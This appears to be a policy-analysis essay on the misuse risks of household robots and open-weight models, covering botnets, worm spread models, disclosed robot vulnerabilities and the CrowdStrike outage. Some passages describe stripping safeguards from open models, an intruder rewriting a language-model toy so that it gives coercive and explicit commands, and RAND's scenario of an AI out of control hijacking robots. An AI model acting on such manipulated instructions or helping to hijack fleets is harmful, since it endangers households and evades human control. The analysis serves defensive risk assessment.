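Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never had. But a user can still supply the missing information later, such as by connecting the model to a search tool. Researchers also can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which abilities. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, and would judge an open model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make of it.

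If safeguards on open models are easy to remove, the time these models take to catch up with closed ones matters more. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page collects further comparisons, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) provides the most recent.

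| Measured by | Month in 2026 | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |

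These figures compare publicly available models, so they exclude any stronger models that companies keep private. Even so, refusing to publish a model seems to delay the spread of its capabilities by months rather than years. AISI had measured a longer gap of 6 to 10 months in models from most of 2025.

A few months can still mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks, was well behind the leading American models. But its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

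Given these results, the finding of low marginal risk for automated searches looks dated. When Kapoor and colleagues made it in 2024, they knew of no successful criminal use and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AISI has since measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models from April 2026. Defenders may still benefit more than attackers, but the 2024 finding is not enough to establish that, and a similar finding about today's home robots could become outdated just as quickly.

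American policy remains permissive. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that a White House plan for voluntary testing of advanced models exempts American open-weight ones. The government may review open models later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). This order is strange, since testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw.

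Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors.

The European Union asks more of developers. Under the code of practice for its AI Act, the developer of an open model that poses systemic risk must test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Tse and colleagues note that someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become legally responsible as its provider. That rule could be a useful precedent for regulating people who modify robots, though it is easier to apply to a company than to a household.

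Some developers have voluntarily adopted staged release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A company can stop a staged release at any point until the weights are public.

### Why a robot is harder to spread than a file

The biggest difference between an open model and a robot is how easily each can be copied. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Once a model is trained, another copy costs almost nothing. A million robots at NEO's price would cost $20 billion, and the world's humanoid makers would need about 20 years to build them at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Production is growing fast, but it still depends on factories, supply chains and repair services,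 as Alt and colleagues point out.

Using a robot is expensive too, compared with a cyberattack. One long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2. A criminal could repeat it hundreds of times for the price of one NEO robot. Each robot also needs regular charging and can be in only one place at a time.

This slower spread gives governments time to react. If the owners of the first 50,000 capable robots commit an alarming number of crimes, a government can halt sales long before there are a million. It could also restrict motors, batteries or other parts. Even for open-weight models, Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Robots have more of these chokepoints than model files do.

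Police can also seize a robot, whereas nobody can collect every copy of a published model. But they first have to identify the robot and find it, which may take too long to stop a single catastrophic act and would be slow for thousands of robots. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or altering robots may require visits to many homes, hospitals and warehouses. A remote stop would be faster, but it would have to use the same connection that makes the robots vulnerable to an attack on the maker.

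Physical misuse is also easier to notice than misuse of a downloaded model on a private computer, which the developer may never learn about. People on a street can see a humanoid carrying something suspicious. They are less likely to see misuse that happens indoors, including in a laboratory.

The comparison makes robots look worse in one respect, because the argument that openness helps defenders applies poorly to physical harm. A program that finds a security flaw for an attacker can also find it for the defender, who can then fix it on millions of computers. A robot that helps one person make a weapon does not give the neighbours a similar defence, even if they all own the same model. Robots could help care for the sick or clean up after an attack, but that would take far longer than installing a software update. The argument still applies to finding flaws in the robot's own software.

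### When the owner replaces the software

The open-weight precedent applies most directly to a robot's software, which is as easy to copy as any other file. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups that might misuse an open model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users don't need the skills of the others, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, anyone can download it.

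The same could happen with robots. One skilled owner might find a way to remove the restrictions from a popular humanoid and post the method online, where thousands of others could use it without understanding how it works. They would already have the robots at home, so the slow pace of manufacturing would no longer protect anyone. Many more people would suddenly be able to misuse a robot, but unlike in a hijacking, each robot would still obey its own owner, and no one would control more robots than before.

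Owners already alter simpler machines, usually for harmless reasons. A free program called Valetudo lets people run certain robot vacuums without the maker's cloud service, so maps of their homes stay private. Riders remove speed limits from electric scooters, and some drone owners have disabled geofencing, the software that keeps drones out of mapped areas. A humanoid's owner might want to repair it without the maker's permission, or keep it working after the maker goes bankrupt. The access needed for such changes could also let an owner remove a safety limit.

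Vermeer and colleagues propose making robots resistant to tampering, so that malicious people cannot easily disable safety features or add dangerous equipment. Robots might also accept updates only while connected by wire to an authorised charging station. These measures would stop most casual misuse, but they would be less effective against an owner who has the robot at home and plenty of time to break into it.

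Outright bans on certain abilities would be hard to enforce. Malicious builders would ignore them, legitimate makers might follow the wording while evading the purpose, and inspectors could not check millions of machines. Vermeer and colleagues raise all these difficulties but still favour bans on the most dangerous combinations, such as weapons on capable civilian robots. That seems reasonable, since even a poorly enforced ban would keep such machines out of ordinary shops.

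Locking the software completely, so that only the maker can change what a robot does, would reduce misuse by owners but let a rogue employee or an intruder at the maker do more harm. A better compromise would lock only a small set of physical limits and let owners change the rest. The most reliable limits would be in the hardware, because a new AI model cannot make a weak motor stronger and few owners would be able to replace all the motors in a humanoid. But as described above, hardware limits cannot prevent misuse that requires only dexterity.

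### Robot models that anyone can download

Open-weight models for robots already exist. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, published the weights of its π0 model in February 2025 and those of the more capable π0.5 that September. Both are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Anyone with a compatible robot and a good graphics card can try them.

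π0.5 can do chores in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen, which Alt and colleagues call impressive. It learned mostly from indirect material. They report that 97.6% of its training examples were things like data from other robots, images from the web and chores that people had broken down into labelled steps. If skills carry over this well from one kind of robot to another, a published model is useful to many more people than the owners of one machine.

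For now, the main limit on such models is that they aren't very good. Users still generally have to adapt them to a particular robot body and task, and tests show that models trained on large, varied collections of robot data fail at unfamiliar manipulation tasks. Someone who wanted a robot to do skilled laboratory work could not simply download a π model and ask for it. But developers are working hard to remove this obstacle, so it would be unwise to count it as a safeguard.

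Other limits are weak. Physical Intelligence cannot observe or switch off a copy of its model running on someone else's computer. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues note that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for malicious people to ignore. Any cap on speed or force has to come from the robot running the model, and whoever built or modified that robot decides whether to include one.

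Removing dangerous material before training, the most durable safeguard for language models, would also be harder for robots. A household robot has to learn to cut, pour and open bottles, and many harmful acts consist of the same movements. A developer could leave out recordings of specialised laboratory procedures without making the robot worse at housework, but the robot would still need the general dexterity those procedures require.

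How long open robot models will trail closed ones is uncertain. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, which uses 60 photographs from three assembly jobs. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. The models only had to reason from photographs, not handle tools. But if open models for robot control lagged by a similar amount, an ability that first appeared in a company's own closely supervised fleet could reach anyone with a suitable robot in less than a year.

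Developers of robot models could release household skills and withhold the most dangerous specialised ones. Tse and colleagues describe early research that trains a language model with selected abilities in separate modules, which a developer can leave out at release. The method has worked only at small scale so far. A well-equipped group could probably train the missing skills back into a robot model using its own recordings of an expert, but most individual owners have neither a laboratory nor an expert to record.

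## Hijacked household devices and botnets

An attacker who wants a hundred robots may not have to buy them. Criminals already hijack millions of cameras, routers and television boxes in other people's homes. A large set of hijacked devices under one attacker's command is called a botnet. Botnets weaken the strongest argument for spreading control. In the earlier calculation, a million robots almost never produced 20,000 harmful ones in the same year, but that assumed the robots were independent. The devices in a botnet are not independent, even if they have different owners, because one attacker controls them all.

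### How one attacker gains control

The attacker starts by searching for devices with a known weakness, such as a missing password. Software does the searching, so looking for a million devices takes the attacker little more work than looking for a thousand. The attacker then installs a malicious program on each device found. If the program is a worm, the newly infected devices also search for vulnerable devices.

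Each infected device then contacts a command server, a computer that the attacker runs or rents, and waits for instructions. When the attacker sends an order, every infected device that is online carries it out.

A hijacked device still belongs to the household, but the attacker can command it and often update it. The owner could unplug it but sees no reason to, because it usually keeps working. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) points out that the average person has no easy way to tell whether a device at home is infected, and that most internet users can't monitor their home network closely enough to find out.

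Botnet operators mostly use hijacked devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. An attack of 100 megabits per second can overwhelm an ordinary server. The largest attacks exceed 1 terabit per second, 10,000 times as much.

### From Mirai to Kimwolf

Mirai made botnets of household devices famous in 2016. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) followed it for seven months and measured a peak of 600,000 infections, with about 100,000 remaining by the end of February 2017.

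The hijacked devices seemed harmless. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* lists home routers, air-quality monitors and personal surveillance cameras. (IoT stands for Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with an internet connection.) Together, these devices temporarily crippled OVH, a large web host, and Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. OVH reported attacks above 1 terabit per second, a record at the time.

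Later botnets grew several times larger. Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* that one, Aisuru, had between 1 and 4 million devices. The security company Synthient counted more than 2 million in Kimwolf, a related botnet of Android devices, with concentrations in countries as far apart as Vietnam, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

All these sizes are rough. The Chinese security firm XLab saw Kimwolf traffic from 2.7 million internet addresses but put the number of devices at 1.8 to 2 million, because home connections change address periodically. Devices in different time zones are also rarely all switched on at once.

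A home router normally hides the devices behind it from strangers on the internet. Kimwolf got past this protection by using residential proxy networks, which route their customers' traffic through other people's home connections, often without those people's meaningful consent. A visitor whose phone secretly belonged to such a network could expose a digital photo frame to Kimwolf just by joining the household's Wi-Fi.

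Two-thirds of the infected devices were cheap Android television boxes. The boxes carried many brand names but relied on a handful of circuit boards with no apparent security, so customers who chose different brands often got the same weakness. A considerable share of the boxes left the factory with malicious software already on them.

### The takedown of March 2026 and what followed

On 19 March 2026, American investigators seized internet domains and virtual servers behind the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Canadian and German police acted against the suspected operators the same day. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had hijacked more than 3 million devices. The operators also sold access to other criminals, who needed no hacking skill.

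KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet. If the charges are true, one man, perhaps with a few partners, could command some 2 million devices. Investigators linked Kimwolf to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second. Divided among 2 million devices, that is about 15 megabits per second each, which many home connections can supply.

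The seizures cut the botnets' operators off from the hijacked devices but left the devices unrepaired. The operators of all four botnets had been competing for the same vulnerable devices, so anyone who built a fifth botnet could hijack them too. Kimwolf had recovered from an earlier attempt to shut down its servers, growing from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from DDoS attacks, publishes the best figures on what happened next. The table combines Cloudflare's counts for the first half and third quarter of 2026 with quarterly totals from The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026).

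| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 terabit per second | All network-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 130 | 10.0 million |
| April to June | 805 | 13.2 million |
| July to September | 251 | 18.2 million |

Cloudflare suggests that the fall in giant attacks from 805 to 251 may reflect the March operation. The timing makes this doubtful, because the number of these attacks first rose sixfold in the quarter after the seizures. Even 251 is nearly double the number in the first quarter, when the four botnets were running for all but the last two weeks.

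The number of giant attacks is also a poor guide to the number of hijacked devices. In the first half of the year, many attackers switched to tricking other people's servers into sending large replies to the victim, which multiplies the traffic the attacker starts with. New botnets have appeared, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot. Cloudflare classified 46.5% of the network-layer traffic it blocked in the third quarter as Mirai traffic, ten years after the original Mirai botnet.

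Other operations show that the pool of hijacked devices is much larger. In May, Dutch authorities acted against a network of at least 17 million devices that ran through about 200 servers in the Netherlands (The Hacker News, 2026). In November, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and probably cut its operators off from another 10 million compromised systems. A botnet's servers are a weak point, just as a maker's are, because each one handles many devices, an average of about 85,000 in the Dutch case. But servers are cheap to replace, so police have to keep repeating the work as long as the devices stay vulnerable.

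### A simple model of spread

How large an outbreak gets depends on how quickly the infection spreads and how quickly people remove it. The simplest model comes from the study of infectious diseases:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

N is the number of devices with the weakness, and I is the number infected at a given time. dI/dt is the rate at which I changes, in devices per day. β is the number of devices that one infected device would infect per day if all the others were healthy. The factor 1 − I/N is the share of devices that are uninfected. As it shrinks, the outbreak slows because more attempts reach devices that are already infected. γ is the rate at which owners, makers or anyone else clean infected devices, so a γ of 0.1 means that they clean about a tenth of them each day. A cleaned device still has the weakness and can be infected again.

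The outbreak levels off when devices are cleaned as fast as new ones are infected, that is, when βI(1 − I/N) = γI. Dividing both sides by βI and rearranging gives I/N = 1 − γ/β. If γ is at least as large as β, the infection dies out.

The table applies this to a million robots, with one infected at the start and β set to 0.5 a day. These values are illustrative.

| Cleaning rate γ, per day | Average time a robot stays infected | Share infected in the long run | Time to reach half that share |
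|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 80% | 34 days |
| 0.4 | 2.5 days | 20% | 122 days |
| 0.5 or more | 2 days or less | None | Never |

If a catastrophe requires 500,000 robots, the attacker would have enough in the first case but not in the second. Cleaning infected robots slightly faster than in the second case would end the outbreak.

The equation does not include the number of owners. A million households with the same vulnerable robot are no safer from a worm than one company with a million of those robots, and may be worse off if the company cleans its machines faster. Splitting the robots evenly among ten makers with separately written software helps, because N would be only 100,000 for a worm that exploits a flaw in one maker's software. The split would also lower β for a worm that searches at random, since most of its attempts would reach robots it could not infect.

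Real outbreaks can be much faster than this example. If Mirai had grown steadily from one device to 65,000 in 20 hours, it would have doubled every 75 minutes, giving a β of about 13 a day. To stop such an outbreak by cleaning alone, people would have to clean devices within two hours of infection on average. Removing the weakness beforehand is more realistic, but with β at 13 and γ at 0.1, more than 99% of devices would need the fix for the outbreak to die out.

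The equation assumes that infected devices infect other devices, so a small outbreak starts slowly. Kimwolf was also worse than the model because its operators could reach millions of homes through proxy networks even with no infected devices left, which helps explain how they rebuilt the botnet in days.

### The Unitree G1 and the importance of distance

The best test of these ideas on a capable robot involves the Unitree G1, a humanoid that weighs about 90 pounds and costs around $20,000. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published flaws that let him take over the G1 EDU, a separate version of the robot, from Bluetooth range. He called the attack wormable, meaning one hijacked G1 could pass it to the next. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an attacker could watch and listen through the robot, replace its AI models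 or turn off collision detection.

Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room. The test shows that one G1 could infect another, but we can't use it to estimate β in a building or a city, where walls weaken the signal and most robots have no other G1 nearby.

Mirai could reach a vulnerable camera on another continent as easily as one next door. A worm that spreads only over Bluetooth can infect only devices within perhaps tens of metres, so its spread depends heavily on how many nearby homes have the same robot. Suppose each home has 20 others in range and 1% of homes own a vulnerable G1. Each robot then has an average of 0.2 others to infect, and most outbreaks end with the first robot.

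The infection could cross a city only if vulnerable robots formed an unbroken chain, each within range of the next. For points scattered at random on a flat map, long chains appear once each point has about 4.5 others in range on average. If each robot had 20 homes in range, more than a fifth of homes would need to have a vulnerable robot. The simple equation does not include this threshold because it treats all robots as able to infect one another.

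Short range therefore gives scattered household ownership a real advantage, because humanoids are much closer together in a warehouse or a university laboratory, where Paganini notes that dozens may work side by side. But range limits only how the infection spreads. Once a hijacked robot is online, its attacker can send it orders from anywhere. Someone could also start new outbreaks by driving through different neighbourhoods with a laptop, and a service centre that handled hundreds of robots could spread the infection between homes that are far apart.

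Laflamme's demonstration depended on a Unitree cloud service that did not check whether an account owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July, before he published, which blocked his exact demonstration without owners having to do anything. The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to fix. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any software version that fixed them.

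Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026), though Laflamme has not checked it himself. He praised Unitree's response, and the company paid him a reward.

This was the second such discovery in a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes another wormable Bluetooth flaw, which researchers had disclosed in September 2025. It affected the G1, the larger H1 humanoid and two models of robot dog because these different machines shared software.

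### AI agents that search for flaws

Few people know how to attack robots, which has given the machines some protection. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argued in *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026) that AI has removed this protection. They had an AI agent called CAI look for weaknesses in three consumer robots, giving it the robots' names but no technical documents. People guided the agent throughout and intervened when a test might affect a maker's cloud systems.

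The agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours of work. The researchers rated 30 of them critical or high in severity.

| Robot | Flaws found | How far an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | At least 267 connected mowers, all at once |
| Hypershell powered exoskeleton | 12 | Any exoskeleton within Bluetooth range, including its motor controls |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Any cleaner within Bluetooth range, up to about 70 metres |

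The number of machines a flaw exposes matters more than the number of flaws in a product. The mower had the fewest flaws, but they exposed every connected mower the researchers could see, because all of the mowers used the same login details and reported to one poorly protected server. An attacker near the window cleaner could turn off its suction while it was attached to a window, which might kill somebody below, but the attack would affect only nearby machines.

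The researchers contacted all three makers before publishing and are withholding the attack details until patches arrive. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions." A company that won't accept reports is unlikely to fix its products quickly, and owners usually can't fix them without the company's help.

Most of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and a security product for robots, so the company benefits if readers conclude that AI makes attacks easy and that robots need better protection. Laflamme, who found the G1 flaws, was an outside collaborator. The company's interest is a reason for caution about the study's broader claims, but it doesn't make the flaws less real.

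The researchers estimated that experts would have needed 33 hours to do the same work, but they did not measure the times under controlled conditions. A separate human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and got similar results. Two of the exoskeleton's flaws were identified by reading its code, without a working attack, and one behavior of the window cleaner's cloud service was observed only once.

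The study also did not test whether an amateur could do this, because security professionals guided the agent. Even so, AI agents have improved since March, and makers would be taking a risk if they kept relying on a shortage of skilled attackers.

Makers can use the same agents to check their robots before selling them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given the code and no hints. This helps only if somebody fixes the bugs they find. In December 2026, a hacker group launched a database of publicly known weaknesses. Attackers could exploit 79% of the assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby, and only about half of the robot-specific ones had a confirmed fix.

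### Why hijacked robots differ from hijacked cameras

Botnets are good evidence that one person can gain control of millions of scattered machines, but weaker evidence that the person could then cause a physical catastrophe. Flooding a website takes only bandwidth, so a hijacked television box in Vietnam is as useful as one across the street from the victim. To cause physical harm, an attacker needs a machine near the target that can do the damage.

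Suppose an attacker hijacks a million robots in a country with 50 million homes, so that one home in 50 has a hijacked robot. A government building with 5,000 homes within a kilometre would have only about 100 of the robots nearby. The others would have to travel, and a robot with a four-hour battery can't walk across a country. Many would also have to get past a locked door or an owner who noticed them leaving. For a coup or an attack on a single place, only the robots that can get there count towards the catastrophe threshold, and they may be a tiny fraction of the botnet.

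The robots would also have to be good at something dangerous. Even if they were humanoids, the attacker would need software that works in thousands of unfamiliar homes, which is much harder to write than a program that floods a website with traffic.

Botnet operators have mostly wanted money, which they make by renting out devices and extorting victims. A criminal with a robot botnet would probably find spying and burglary more profitable than mass violence. But someone with worse intentions could rent the robots, just as customers of the 2026 botnets rented cameras and routers.

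In other respects the comparison understates the danger. A website usually recovers after an attack, and nobody died because police seized Kimwolf's servers nearly five months after XLab first tracked it. A single command to hijacked robots might do irreversible harm before investigators knew the botnet existed.

A home robot is already near the people it could hurt and the stove it could turn on, so distance does not protect its own household. If an attacker ordered 200,000 hijacked robots in one country to start a fire at the same moment and only 1% succeeded, the country would have 2,000 extra house fires.

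## The maker's servers and the shared AI model as single points of failure

The maker of a connected robot has a connection to every machine it has sold. An intruder may be able to use that connection too, instead of breaking into devices one by one as a botnet operator must, even with software doing the work.

Households mostly accept the connection because they want the features it provides, such as an app that works from the office. Makers want it so they can sell new abilities, collect training data and fix mistakes. All the customers then share one service, and software on the maker's server has to keep track of which robot belongs to which customer. If that software makes an error, the first person to notice can gain control of a million separately owned robots.

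### The Eiliko companion robots

Eiliko is a talking toy from Energize Lab that connects to Wi-Fi and uses a large language model to generate what it says. In October 2026, The Verge reported that a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 robots.

The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children, according to TechSpot's account of the investigation, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). The service had also analysed what people said and had written notes on their personalities and relationships. One note recorded that a customer "currently feels isolated." Azdoufal searched the conversations for the word "suicide" and found users asking about death.

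A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko in August to check whether a new customer was exposed too. The reporter talked to the toy for ten minutes the next day, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. When the reporter asked during that conversation whether the toy shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with ..."

Azdoufal also changed how the reporter's Eiliko behaved by altering its memory and the way its language model responded. The toy then addressed the reporter as Martha, invented a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. Some safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test, after the reporter reconnected it to the internet, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

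Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. He altered only one robot, so nobody has demonstrated this, and nobody could do so responsibly. It is plausible because he had already reached the other robots' data, and a program can repeat a change 68,000 times with little effort. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposure.

A toy can do little physical harm, though it can talk to a child when no adult is listening. An intruder with similar access to a humanoid might affect what it does with its hands. The safeguards partly worked, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a well-trained model can resist some bad instructions even after an intruder has reached the server. An intruder who could replace the model would remove that protection.

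Azdoufal had found a similar problem in February, apparently by accident, in the Romo robot vacuum from the Chinese company DJI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, so he could open live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI first said it had already fixed the flaw. About half an hour later, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, Azdoufal showed that thousands of robots were still reporting in, including a journalist's own. DJI later acknowledged a fault in how its server checked permissions and said it had issued patches on 8 and 10 February. It also said it had always encrypted the connection, but encryption that keeps outsiders from reading messages does not stop a server from sending them to the wrong customer.

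### The Shark robot vacuums

The Shark case involved many more machines. Each connected Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that proves the vacuum's identity to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) computers that relay its messages. A policy on the server defines what each certificate's holder may do. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, never limited each certificate's permissions to the vacuum that held it.

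A researcher who publishes as tokay0 took a Shark vacuum apart and copied its certificate, which let him read messages from other Shark vacuums and send them commands. A program on each vacuum ran any command shorter than 1,000 bytes that arrived in a particular field, with full control over the machine. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Shark's system checked which vacuum was connecting (authentication) but did not adequately limit what that vacuum could do (authorisation).

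Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 different Shark vacuum serial numbers in one AWS region, a geographical area containing a group of Amazon's data centres. Of these vacuums, 673,816 (44%) replied when he sent a message to check for the command feature. He did not take over any of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, he tested the attack only on vacuums he had bought himself, including a different model whose camera he then watched through. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

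Even the smaller figure is above 500,000, the highest catastrophe threshold in the earlier calculation. Vacuums cannot cause a catastrophe by running into things, but an attacker could have tried to command that many household machines for little more than the price of one vacuum.

The division into regions gave some protection. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Amazon isolates each region, so a certificate from one does not work in another. But if SharkNinja used the same policy everywhere, an attacker could have got around this by buying a vacuum in each region. Separate regions work well against a local breakdown, such as a fire in a data centre, but much less well against a mistake that the company has copied into all of them.

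Businesses that own robots also depend on the maker's servers. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company, sells service robots to restaurants, hotels, offices, schools and hospitals. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, by the researcher bobdahacker, describes a flaw that affected all of these robots, including ones that deliver medicine. By this account, Pudu fixed the flaw only after the researcher had told its customers. A hospital's own security staff cannot correct permissions on a server that belongs to the supplier.

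| Robot | How many a researcher could apparently reach | What the researcher did | How the maker responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiliko | 68,000 | Read conversations and altered one robot | Would not answer questions |
| DJI Romo | Nearly 7,000 | Showed thousands of robots reporting in live | Patched its server on 8 and 10 February 2026 |
| Shark | 673,816 replied in one region | Took over vacuums that he had bought | Fixed the flaw on its server on 20 July 2026 |

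### The connection that exposes a fleet can also repair it

SharkNinja was slow to fix the flaw. tokay0 says he reported it on 1 March 2026 and that SharkNinja acknowledged his report on 12 March. On 27 April the company told him the matter was under review, and on 3 July it promised to finish by 10 July, but it missed that date. He published on 13 July, with the flaw still open, as CyberInsider confirms. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, 141 days after the report but only a week after he published. The next day it said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability."

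SharkNinja could fix the flaw simply by correcting the permissions in its own AWS account, and owners did not have to install anything or even know about it. If each household had needed to act, the flaw would have lasted much longer in many homes. The connection that could have let one vacuum command hundreds of thousands of others also let the company close the flaw for all of them at once, though it did so ten days after the date it had promised.

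Being able to repair robots over the internet is a real advantage of central control, but it is easy to exaggerate. These vacuums needed the repair only because they were connected, since a vacuum that never went online would not have accepted commands from a stranger's vacuum. Tom's Hardware notes that breaches like these have increased interest in robot vacuums that keep their maps and camera images off the maker's servers.

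Repairing the server also doesn't change the software on the robots. If a criminal had used the flaw before 20 July to install a program on some vacuums, correcting the permissions would not have removed it. The correction also would not have changed the program that runs incoming commands. The vacuums presumably still run commands from SharkNinja's own systems, so an intruder in those systems could do what tokay0 did without needing a certificate.

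The trade-off can be written down roughly. Let *a* be the yearly chance that someone takes over a fleet through the maker's connection. Let *b* be the chance of a mass takeover by any other route, such as a worm, if the maker sends no fixes, and *c* the lower chance if it does. When all three are small, the connection reduces the total risk if

a < b − c

Suppose *b* is 2% and *c* is 0.5%. The connection then makes the fleet safer as long as *a* stays below 1.5%. For a robot with no wireless link, *b* is close to zero, so the connection cannot reduce the risk of hijacking. The connection could still be worth having for other reasons, such as fixing a fault that makes the robot drop things on people. The case for maker control is therefore strongest for robots that would be online anyway, and most owners want theirs to be online.

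### When the maker makes an honest mistake

A central update can do enormous damage even when no attacker is involved. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for intruders. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the file used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have accessed, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for catching bad files before release missed this one because it also had a bug.

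Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, because the buyers of this kind of protection were large organisations. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many computers that already had the file crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Technicians generally had to start each of these machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted they also needed its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. Those percentages included computers that had never crashed, so the share of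 crashed computers that had recovered was somewhat lower.

SharkNinja could repair its vacuums remotely because they still worked and the mistake was on the server. CrowdStrike's mistake disabled the machines that needed the repair, so the company could not fix them remotely. A robot maker should expect both situations. If a bad update stopped a million robots and each needed a visit, 10,000 technicians each making eight visits a day would take twelve and a half days. Owners could do some of the work themselves if the robots had a button that restored the previous software, provided the update had not also broken that function.

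Customers' update settings did not protect them. Many organisations had set Falcon to run an older, better-tested version, but CrowdStrike sent this type of file to every version at once. The same could happen to a household that told its robot to delay updates, if the maker did not count a new AI model or a list of banned objects as an update. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages.

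A fleet that stops is usually much less dangerous than one that attacks people, so an accident like CrowdStrike's would probably be far from catastrophic as long as households had other ways to cope. It would be more serious if millions of elderly or disabled people relied on robots for food and medicine. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots should install updates only while at rest, partly to limit the harm from a glitch. This would prevent an update from crashing a robot while it carries a pan of boiling water, but it wouldn't help someone waiting in bed the next morning for a robot that won't start.

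Mistakes that leave the robots running may be worse than ones that stop them. An update that doubled the force of a robot's grip would not crash the software, and the maker might first learn of it from reports of injuries. Such errors seem less likely than a simple failure, since there are more ways for a program to stop working than to keep working and do harm. But a company that updates a million robots every month has many chances to make one.

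### RAND's scenario of a mass hijacking

In the RAND study, Vermeer and colleagues consider someone doing this on purpose. They warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, which might be a hostile state or an AI system out of human control. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee, because it would already be inside the home or office.

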